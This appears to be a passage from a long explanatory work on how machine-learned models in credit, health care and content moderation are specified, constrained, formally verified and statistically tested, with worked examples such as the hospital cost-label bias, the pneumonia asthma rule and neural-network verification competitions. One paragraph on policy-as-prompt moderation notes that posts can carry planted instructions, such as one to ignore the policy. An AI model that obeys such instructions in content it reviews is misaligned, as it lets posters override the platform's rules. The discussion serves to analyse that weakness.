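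The tool treated the two groups about equally when measured against its label, cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

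The gap arises because cost reflects how much care patients receive. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why Black patients received less care, including poverty, difficulty getting to appointments and mistrust of doctors. The tool didn't use race as an input, so removing race could not have helped, and predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced the gap more closely. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment line with sicker Black patients below it until patients near the line were equally sick in both groups. The proportion of patients above the line who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

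They then trained new models on the hospital's data in the same way but with different labels. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the label was cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at predicting spending, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Doctors had the final say on enrolment but corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had followed the scores.

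The study covered one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes, and the researchers later developed a corrected version. The study also changed what reviewers are told to look for. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, from 2022, asks whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, from September 2026, argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label. That is probably true of a check limited to whether cost is well measured and predictable. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which hospitals already hold, so checking the label against the algorithm's purpose would have revealed it much earlier.

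The lender can make the same comparison. If it charged some borrowers higher interest in the past, the extra cost may have caused some of their defaults, and a model trained on those defaults will rate similar people as bad risks.

### The data, and the models they leave open

Requirements on the data specify which cases the records must include, how many of each, from what period, and how the labels are checked. Salay and Czarnecki propose replacing a full specification with these requirements and the strongest set of exact properties that developers can write down.

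A data requirement would have exposed a problem with the model's estimate that the applicant with a credit score of 612 had a 3.9% chance of default. The old policy refused everyone below 620, so the estimate only extrapolates from applicants with higher scores. If the lender had required, say, 1,000 known outcomes in every 20-point band where the model would decide, it would have had to buy data from a less cautious lender, approve a small random sample of lower-scoring applicants, or not use the model in that range.

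When the data leave a gap like this, how the model fills it can depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights, then determine which of these models it produces.

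Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

and the early data reveal only this difference. Suppose infections are growing by 0.3 a day. That fits β = 0.8 with D = 2, because 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and it fits β = 0.35 with D = 20 equally well, because 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.3. On the same equations, about 8% of the population is infected at the peak in one case and 58% in the other. More data from the first weeks would not help anyone choose between them. Information from outside would, such as a study of how long patients stay infectious.

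D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in systems designed for real use. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point of the final training stage. The copies performed similarly on the standard test but varied more on pictures from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. Two of them gave closely matching risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the fifth. In another experiment, 100 language models identified whom a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. However, the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some relied on stereotypes far more than others. These models are small by current standards, but they differ because the training data lacks information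 that a larger model wouldn't supply.

Underspecification differs from the fault in the hospital scores, where the label was wrong, so any accurate model of cost would have underrated Black patients' needs. With underspecification, even when the label is good, one copy of the model can be safe and another unsafe, though both do equally well on the usual accuracy test. Two models of the lender's data could produce the same results for everyone above 620 but give the 612 applicant a 3.9% and a 6% chance of default. With a 5% cut-off, the applicant would get the loan under the first model but not the second.

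### Properties that must always hold

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the expected behaviour explicitly enough for a test to prove the model wrong. Some such requirements apply to every possible input without determining the output. Salay and Czarnecki call a set of them a *partial specification*.

The clause on missed payments is an example. Let x and x′ be two applications that are identical except that x′ has more missed payments, and let p be the estimated chance of default. The requirement is that

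p(x′) ≥ p(x)

for every such pair. This property is called *monotonicity*, meaning that raising one input never moves the output in the wrong direction. It doesn't say what either estimate should be, but it covers billions of pairs that the lender has never seen. The clause on sex is an *invariant*, a change to the input that must leave the output alone. If g is the operation that changes the recorded sex on an application, then p(g(x)) = p(x) for every x. A model that never receives this field satisfies the invariant automatically, which says nothing about whether other inputs act as substitutes for it.

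Developers can search the training data for examples that violate such properties, choose a type of model that satisfies them by design, penalise violations during training, check the finished model, and block outputs that violate them once the model is in use. Whether anyone can prove that a model satisfies a property for all inputs depends on the type of model.

Partial specifications work much better in credit than in vision or moderation. Salay and Czarnecki offer a sufficient condition for vision, that a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected, is a pedestrian. It misses a person in a wheelchair, which is acceptable because a sufficient condition needn't catch everyone. But a computer can't check it without a definition of a leg, which is no easier to write than a definition of a pedestrian. A moderation rule that credible threats against private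 individuals always violate the policy has a similar problem, because at least two of its terms need interpretation. A lender avoids this problem because a missed payment is already a field in a database.

### Error limits by group

The last clause requires the lender to decide what "similar chance" means, and reasonable measures can conflict. Suppose a model sorts applicants into a low-risk band, where 2% default, and a high-risk band, where 20% default. The lender refuses everyone in the high-risk band. These default rates are the same in two groups of 1,000 people, but group A has 100 in the high-risk band and group B has 300.

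In group A, the lender refuses 80 of the 962 borrowers who would have repaid, or 8.3%. In group B, it refuses 240 of 926, or 25.9%. The scores are equally accurate for both groups, yet the lender is about three times as likely to refuse a borrower who would have repaid if they are in group B. The model would fail a five-percentage-point limit on the gap in wrongful refusals, but pass if the limit applied to the accuracy of the risk estimates instead.

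No general method determines which measure to use. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, published in 2024, reports that health care had no agreed quantitative way to check routinely whether models in use lead to biased results. The lender therefore has to choose a measure, explain the choice and set the limit before seeing the results. It also needs to know or estimate which group each applicant belongs to, which many application forms don't record.

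An error limit is only as useful as the label used to measure the errors. The hospital tool would have met a limit on errors in predicted cost because its cost predictions were about right for both races.

### The written policy as a prompt

Large language models offer what looks like a way to recover the specification. With *policy-as-prompt*, the model receives the written policy as part of its instructions, so nobody has to label thousands of posts to convey it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the input as a single piece of text:

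q = instruction + policy + content

The model uses q to estimate the probability that the content violates the policy. Its input includes both the policy and the post that the policy is supposed to govern, whereas in a rule system programmers turned the policy into the program.

The approach works fairly well. Majumdar and colleagues gave several models Bluesky's policy and compared their decisions on 1,000 random posts with those of human annotators. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 score of 0.60, which combines the share of flagged posts that were real violations (55%) and the share of violations it found (67%). Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Giving Gemini earlier decisions instead of the policy produced almost the same score, 0.59, at about three times the cost, so the policy text was about as informative as the examples. But the sample contained only about 27 violations,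 so different decisions on a few posts would change these scores noticeably.

Other results from the same study show that the text controls the decisions only loosely. When the researchers asked two models to cite the passages behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either. Some of those rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and a citation doesn't prove that a passage influenced the decision. With a program, a coverage report would show which rules had run. A model specialised in safety did worse than the general model it was built from, scoring 0.14 against 0.44, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap.

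Palla and colleagues also point out that an ambiguous phrase in a prompt can affect every decision, whereas one annotator's misreading has little effect when a model learns the policy from thousands of labels. If a decision is wrong, it may be hard to tell whether the prompt's wording, the model's interpretation or a combination of the two caused the error.

In July 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, by Neumann, Turk and colleagues, argued that a policy supplied in a prompt can't govern a model's behaviour absolutely. One reason is that the model's developer also sets standing instructions, which take priority over the platform's policy. A platform for surgeons might allow graphic images of operations and find that the model still flags them. Some developers publish documents describing the behaviour they intend. Posts can also contain instructions, such as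 one to ignore the policy. The model has to interpret both the policy and the post as text in its prompt, whereas a post can't normally change a rule in a program.

The argument draws on *Prompt Governance?*, a broader review from June 2026 in which Neumann, Sargeant and Singh analysed 287 papers on standing instructions to language models. They found contradictory evidence about nearly everything such instructions are supposed to achieve. Some studies report that written priorities make models safer and more consistent, while others report that models lose track of instructions in long texts or follow a lower-priority instruction over a higher one. They warn of a "false sense of control" among policymakers, who can regulate a prompt's text without regulating what the model does.

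This is a strong objection to treating a prompt as a program, but a weaker one to using a prompt for moderation. Many of the posts in question used to go to human moderators, and a written policy never bound them the way code binds a computer. They could, however, discuss a hard case, explain a decision and take responsibility for it. The July paper concludes that models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation. The lender can refuse everyone under 18 with one line of code, whereas a language model told to do this would probably refuse almost all of them.

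*Case as Judge* (November 2026) describes a newer design that moves a platform's policy back out of the prompt and into a library of decided cases. For each new post, the system retrieves similar cases and decides the outcome by a vote among their labels. Staff change the policy by editing the library, without retraining the model or writing a new prompt. In the test collection of 50,000 posts, a policy change altered the correct label for 10,000. Staff can look up the precedents behind a decision, which improves traceability. But the library is still a finite set of examples, and a fixed learned model determines which posts count as similar, so a post unlike any precedent is as much of a problem as one unlike anything in a training set.

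## Choosing a model that can be read, constrained or proved

Once a lender has written down what its new model must do, its choice of model type largely determines whether anyone can show that the model complies. Some models are simple enough to read. Developers can train more complex ones in a way that guarantees a particular property. A program can also try to prove that a finished model has the property. These approaches can reduce accuracy, rule out real patterns or need a lot of computing. Organisations often combine them.

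### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes how they used eight methods to predict death from the findings at admission. The data included 46 facts about each of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died.

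One method learned if-then rules from the data. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, the rule-learning program also learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than patients in general.

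The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. If hospitals had used a model with this pattern to decide who could go home, these patients would have missed the care that kept them alive.

The team decided not to use its neural network on patients, although by some measures it was the most accurate model. The network had presumably learned the same pattern, and the researchers knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs. But they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the network might have recommended sending them home. Even a small model can be unreadable. This one had only eight units between its inputs and its output, and about 600 weights.

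The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

It is less clear how much accuracy they gave up. Caruana and colleagues report AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, a large gap, but on the dataset of 14,199 patients the gap was about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues measured the share of patients predicted to survive who had died, and found all eight methods within one percentage point of each other on that dataset. They estimated that showing a difference between logistic regression and any other method would take at least 27,000 cases, and in one comparison more than two million.

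Reading the rule also revealed a problem in the data that no choice of model could solve. Every patient in the records had been in hospital. As Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged, using any model trained on those records means assuming that people who seldom die in hospital would do no worse at home, and asthmatics are a clear exception. A lender that has outcomes only for the borrowers it approved has a similar gap. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) later widened the predicted outcome from death to include severe complications and admission to intensive care. Intensive care then counts as a sign of danger even when the patient survives, so successful treatment is less likely to hide the danger.

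### Additive models

Logistic regression is readable because each input has one weight, but a single weight forces the effect to follow a straight line. Ten more years of age must add the same amount to z at 30 as at 80. A *generalised additive model* replaces each weight with a curve:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The same formula as before turns z into a probability. Each function f depends on one input, and the algorithm fits its shape to the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a weight multiplied by the input. Because the contributions are added together, a reviewer can draw each function as a graph and see exactly what that input does to every prediction.

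Caruana and colleagues trained such a model on the old pneumonia records. Its baseline z is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. The graph for age stays near −0.25 up to age 50 and is about 0.35 from the mid-80s onward. If all the other graphs contribute zero, a 40-year-old has a z of −2.45 and a 7.9% risk, and an 86-year-old has a z of −1.85 and a 13.6% risk.

Some effects depend on two inputs together. In these data, cancer raised the risk most in the youngest adults. The researchers therefore allowed some functions of two inputs, each of which a reviewer can view as a coloured grid. Their algorithm fits the single-input curves first, then ranks the 1,035 possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining error. The final model added ten pairs to the 46 single-input curves, so a doctor would have 56 graphs to inspect.

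The graph for asthma again showed it lowering the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, probably for the same reason, and nobody on the original project had noticed either effect. The heart-rate graph looked so strange that the researchers went back to the data and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120. The database had stored normal readings as zero, which was also its code for a missing reading.

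An expert can delete a graph or redraw it. The algorithm centres each graph on zero across the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average prediction about right. This is close to changing a single rule, but deleting the asthma graph removes false reassurance without revealing the true risk of an asthmatic at home, which a doctor has to supply from elsewhere. Because inputs overlap, a model retrained without asthma data may also attribute some of the same effect to wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs would change other graphs too, so someone has to review old edits after every refit.

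### What readability costs

The researchers compared their additive models with less readable ones on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives each model's AUC, where higher is better.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
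| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Additive models with pairwise interactions matched boosted trees, while plain logistic regression did worse, especially on the larger task. These figures are more than ten years old and come from researchers presenting their own method. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), a broader comparison, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common machine-learning methods on 20 sets of tabular data, and similarly found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A lender can't learn from public datasets how much accuracy it would lose on its own records, but it can find out by training both kinds of model on them.

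The comparison also depends on which errors matter. When Ambrosino and colleagues had their rule learner treat all errors alike, it classified 90% of patients correctly. But it rated 99% of them low risk, and nearly 10% of those died. When they counted each false reassurance as 30 times worse than a false alarm, overall accuracy dropped to 45%, but only 1% of the patients rated low risk died. This was roughly the rate the doctors had asked for, so the second model was more useful despite its lower accuracy.

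A model in a readable form can still be too large for anyone to read in full. The model for predicting returns to hospital had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 graphs, and nobody will study them all. For a single patient, often fewer than 100 of the graphs matter, and software can sort these by their effect. Reviewers can therefore use such a model to explain individual decisions well, but they have much weaker assurance that it contains no other rule like the asthma one.

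A model with few inputs can also be hard to understand. FinRegLab describes a developer with four similar measures of a customer's highest credit limit, which differ only in the accounts they count. A conventional model might include two of them without anyone knowing what risk each one captures. Models of text and images are harder to understand because a single pixel or word fragment means little by itself, so a moderator would learn almost nothing from a graph of its effect.

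### Keeping an effect in one direction

A lender can forbid a bad pattern in advance instead of relying on someone to spot it. The usual constraint is monotonicity, which here means that another missed payment must never lower the estimated risk if nothing else on the application changes. The lender's clause on missed payments already requires this.

XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, can enforce the condition while it builds each tree. Suppose it considers splitting applicants by whether they have missed a payment, and calculates provisional scores of −0.4 for those who haven't and 0.2 for those who have. If the scores were in the opposite order, it would reject the split. Later splits could still upset the order, so the program takes the midpoint, −0.1, as a ceiling for all scores on the first branch and a floor for all scores on the second. An applicant who moves from the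 first branch to the second then can't get a lower score, however the program divides the branches later. Since every tree satisfies the condition, so does their sum.

Neural networks need a different method. *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks* (Turner, Jordan and Joshua, 2020), a patent belonging to the credit bureau Equifax, requires the product of the weights to be positive along every path from an input, through one unit in each layer, to the output. A path with weights of 0.5 and 2 passes, as does one with −0.5 and −2, but one with 0.5 and −2 fails. Raising an input can never lower the output if the network meets this requirement and the function inside each unit never decreases. A developer would first have to reverse inputs that ought to reduce risk, such as length of credit history.

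In training, the method adds a penalty to the prediction error when paths fail the requirement, and increases the penalty if the network still breaks it. Afterwards, anyone with the weights can check the result. A network with 20 inputs and two layers of ten units has 2,000 paths, which a computer can multiply out almost instantly. The requirement is stricter than necessary, because a slightly negative path would do no harm if positive ones always outweighed it. Turner and colleagues also note that training monotone networks can take a lot of computing.

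Lenders have good reasons to want these constraints. A refused applicant would rightly object to a model that would have approved them if they had missed one more payment. Constraints also guard against chance patterns in sparse data. If a lender's records cover only a dozen people with five missed payments, and most of them happened to repay, an unconstrained model may treat five missed payments as safer than four. Constraints make it easier to give accurate reasons for a refusal too, since each input moves the score in a known direction.

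The guarantee holds only while the other inputs stay fixed, but a missed payment also lowers the applicant's credit score and may add a late fee to the balance. The combined change can't help the applicant if the lender has constrained the model correctly on all these inputs, though it might if any of them is left unconstrained.

### When risk falls and then rises

Some real patterns are not monotone. FinRegLab gives the example of credit utilisation, the share of available credit that a person uses. People with average utilisation may be safer borrowers than both those close to their limits and those who almost never borrow.

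Suppose a lender has three equal groups of applicants. The default rate is 8% among light users of credit, 3% among moderate users and 12% among heavy users. A model that must never lower its risk estimate as utilisation rises can't rate moderate users as safer than light users. If utilisation is the only input, its best estimate for both groups is their average, 5.5%. A lender that refuses anyone above 5% would then refuse everyone, including the moderate users, who are the least likely to default.

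In a real model, other inputs would separate some of these people, so the loss would be smaller. The lender could also add a yes-or-no input that marks applicants who hardly use credit, and apply the constraint only to the rest. According to FinRegLab, lenders that constrain their models in this way may allow exceptions where a relationship is particularly strong and intuitive. Each exception needs a written justification, much like an exception to a credit policy.

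Medicine has many more such patterns. In the pneumonia model, risk was higher for patients with a low temperature or a high fever, and for those with a very slow or very fast heart rate. A triage model with monotone constraints on the raw readings would miss the danger at one end of each range. Developers can instead require that predicted risk never falls as a reading moves further from the normal range, but they then have to decide what is normal, and a normal heart rate differs between an athlete and a newborn.

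A constraint also protects only against errors that someone has foreseen. A developer who required that asthma never lower the risk would have blocked the asthma rule without reading the model. Few people would have thought to add the same requirement for chest pain, and the researchers discovered that problem only because they looked at the graphs.

### A proof with two trees

Developers can also train a model without the constraint and have a program try to prove the property afterwards. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, explain that such a method must be *sound*, meaning that any property it establishes is true of the program it analyses. A sound proof covers every input rather than only those tried in a test. This is established practice for ordinary code. Aircraft makers use an analyser called Astrée to show that programs of up to a few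 million lines are free of certain kinds of error, such as invalid arithmetic.

Tree models suit this approach because their output changes only at the thresholds. For example, a credit model might start z at −3.9 and add the outputs of two trees. Tree 1 adds 0.6 if the applicant has missed any payments and 0.1 otherwise. Tree 2 adds nothing if debt payments are at most 40% of income. Above 40%, it adds 0.5 for fewer than two missed payments and 0.3 for two or more.

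| Debt payments | Missed payments | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total added | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.2% |
| Up to 40% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Up to 40% | 2 or more | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Over 40% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Over 40% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.7% |
| Over 40% | 2 or more | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4.7% |

These six rows cover every possible applicant, including combinations that are not in the lender's records. With debt payments up to 40%, another missed payment never reduces the risk. Above 40%, a second missed payment lowers it from 5.7% to 4.7%. With a 5% cut-off, the lender would refuse someone in this group who had missed one payment but approve an otherwise identical person who had missed two.

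Now suppose that tree 2 switches from 0.5 to 0.3 at one missed payment instead of two. The totals for people with high debt payments become 0.6 with none and 0.9 with one or more, so the property holds for everyone. Tree 2 still lowers the score for missed payments, but tree 1 raises it by more. XGBoost's constraint would have rejected tree 2 because it applies to each tree separately. Proof after training can therefore allow models that satisfy the property but that a constraint during training would exclude.

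Listing every case soon becomes impossible. A model with 300 trees and eight end points in each has, in theory, 8³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 271 digits. Most are contradictory because they would require, for example, the same person to have missed no payments and two payments. Verification programs save work by calculating limits for large groups of cases at once.

Suppose the lender wants proof that the original two trees always give a total of at least 0.5 for anyone with debt payments over 40%. The lowest possible values are 0.1 from tree 1 and 0.3 from tree 2. Their total of 0.4 is too low to prove the property, but no real applicant gets both values. The program therefore splits the group by number of missed payments. With fewer than two, the total is at least 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and with two or more it is exactly 0.9. Both are above 0.5, so the property holds. Alternating between calculating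 limits and splitting cases is called *branch and bound*.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, built proof of this sort into training. They worked on security problems such as detecting spam accounts and spam links on Twitter, where an attacker can change some features of an account at little cost. They wanted to guarantee, among other properties, that such changes alone could never get spam past the model if it would otherwise detect it confidently. Their method adds trees to the model, searches for a case that breaks the property, adjusts the model to fix that case and repeats until it proves that none is left. A spam-account model with five proved properties caught 5.4% less spam than an ordinary boosted-tree model and raised 0.1% more false alarms. A card-fraud team could ask for similar guarantees about details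 that a thief can easily vary, such as the time of a purchase, but would have to decide whether they were worth a comparable loss of accuracy.

### From a collision-avoidance table to neural networks

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters and stored it in a table of about two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

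Each network has five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and its direction. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The table specifies what to do at the points it lists, but the networks also give advice between those points, so engineers wrote separate properties. One states that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A verifier can check this property because it consists of ranges for the five inputs and a comparison between outputs.

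The networks contain 300 ReLUs, units that output zero if their weighted input is negative and otherwise pass it through unchanged. For any fixed combination of units passing their inputs through and units outputting zero, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on such proofs.

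Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided most of the splitting by extending the simplex method, a classic procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, the procedure lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It considers the on and off cases separately only when necessary, and often this isn't needed. Reluplex could therefore handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

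The usual set of ACAS Xu checks applies four properties to all 45 networks and six more to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per check.

These proofs cover only the networks. They don't show that the advice matches the table everywhere, or that a drone that has a faulty sensor or turns slowly will avoid a collision. ACAS Xu was also unusually well suited to proof because it had only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and a table that already contained the intended behaviour.

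### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Eleven teams entered the 2026 competition, compared with eight the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 checks, or 94%, by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. It uses a form of branch and bound that runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

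The networks included fully connected networks, image classifiers, aircraft and drone controllers, malware detectors and small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They ranged from about 100 weights to 138 million in VGGNet-16, an image classifier from the 2010s. A lender's network would be small compared with VGGNet-16, but the leading language models are thousands of times larger.

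The 94% figure overstates what verifiers can do in practice. Researchers who propose checks often simplify the networks so that the tools can handle them. For one set of checks, they reduced transformers to two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. Many of the properties are also modest. A typical one is that no tiny change to the colours of a single picture will alter its label, which guarantees nothing about other pictures.

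Monotonicity is more demanding because it compares two inputs across their whole range. The competition's old format for writing properties couldn't express a comparison between two runs of the same network. A version introduced in 2026 can, and the organisers used it for 50 monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks.

Making a model provable can also reduce its accuracy. One set of checks used networks that developers had designed to be provable and trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks label well over 90% of these photographs correctly. A provable network that had to tolerate very small colour changes labelled 84% correctly, and the verifier could prove that its answer was both correct and stable for 66%. With changes four times as large, the figures fell to 57% and 35%. Across six such networks, about 5% of 60,000 proofs were still unfinished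 after 1,000 seconds. Image networks are a hard case, however, so these results are weak evidence of the losses to expect in a credit model with a few dozen inputs.

Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs too. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding also causes problems, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers don't use it. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the limit can be valid or invalid depending on the software that runs the network. They eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. Until then, a lender would be wise to run two verifiers and leave a margin around any limit that matters.

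### Why harassment is a different problem

Even with faster verifiers, no one could prove that a moderation model treats harassment correctly. A proof needs a mathematical definition of the set of inputs it covers, and harassment, unlike a missed payment, has no such definition. If someone could write one precise enough for a verifier, they could use it as the moderation rule instead of the model.

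The competition's set of checks on sentences, called safeNLP, illustrates the difficulty. In one part, a classifier must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers take one such question and generate variations with typing errors, different words and new phrasing. A language model converts each version into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then find the smallest 30-dimensional box containing all the versions, and the verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives the right answer everywhere inside it.

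A successful proof applies only to the box, not to the language model that produced the numbers. The box may miss phrasings that nobody generated and include sentences with another meaning. The proof is much weaker than one about every way of asking the question, but it still has some value. Ladner and colleagues mention the idea of using a verified classifier as a filter in front of a larger system.

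Harassment is harder to define than that question because it also depends on things outside the text. "See you outside your office tomorrow" may be a lunch arrangement or a threat, depending on who wrote it and what they have done before. A platform can still guarantee narrow properties. For example, if it converts every post to lower case before the model processes it, capitalization can never change a decision. But the platform can only estimate how often its decisions are right, using samples of posts that people have judged.

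## Testing on samples when cases cannot be enumerated

Testers evaluate most learned models statistically, by running them on a sample of cases for which people have decided the right answer and counting the mistakes. This replaces the rule tables and branch coverage they used for hand-written rules, but it supports a weaker claim. A platform can't prove that its moderation model recognises harassment, and a hospital can't prove that its triage model recognises every emergency.

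ONCOCIN's Cytoxan rules used three yes-or-no conditions, so eight tests, one for each combination of answers, show which rules apply to any patient who could come to the clinic. Testing a learned model on a sample supports only a claim about its error rate, such as that it is wrong in at most 1 in 10,000 cases like those sampled, and doesn't guarantee that it is right about any particular patient.

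### Three divided by the number of cases

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of cases. The chance that it handles n independent cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this value of p the 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

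If a model handles 300 randomly sampled cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 47,000 cases, and with two, about 63,000. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each case, which in triage may mean paying several doctors to read it.

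Only cases that could show the failure count towards the sample size n. To measure how often a model misses sepsis, a hospital needs patients who have sepsis. If 3.3% of visits involve sepsis, the hospital has to collect records from about 9,000 visits to get 300 such patients.

The cases must also be independent. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the system never underestimated the urgency of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, in 128 responses. If these were 128 independent cases, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 2.3%. But the responses were all variations on the same four emergencies, and for four independent cases the exact bound is 53%. Even 53% is optimistic, because the researchers chose textbook emergencies instead of drawing cases at random. Repeating a case shows how consistent the answers are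 but adds little evidence about other cases.

The most important assumption is that future cases will resemble the sample. Suppose a triage model always misjudges one infection, which 1 in 20,000 patients has. A random sample of 30,000 patients has a 22% chance of including no one with the infection, so the test could easily find no failures. The model's failure rate is then below the bound of 1 in 10,000. If an outbreak later infects 1 in 100 patients, the failure rate rises to 1%, a hundred times the bound, although nobody has changed the model.

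### Held-out data and the Epic sepsis model

The easiest sample to obtain is *held-out data*, records that developers set aside before training. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes testing on such data as the standard way to estimate a model's error rate. According to the paper, this method assumes that training, test and future cases all come from the same distribution, which is hard to ensure once a system is in use. Held-out records also share any fault in the training labels, as the lender's held-back loans do.

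The best-known example in hospitals is a sepsis prediction model from Epic Systems, whose software keeps patient records for more than half of US hospitals. The first version, released in 2018, used a form of logistic regression to score each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the same measure used for the pneumonia models, and a coin toss would score 0.5 on it.

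In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The AUC was 0.63. With alerts set at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

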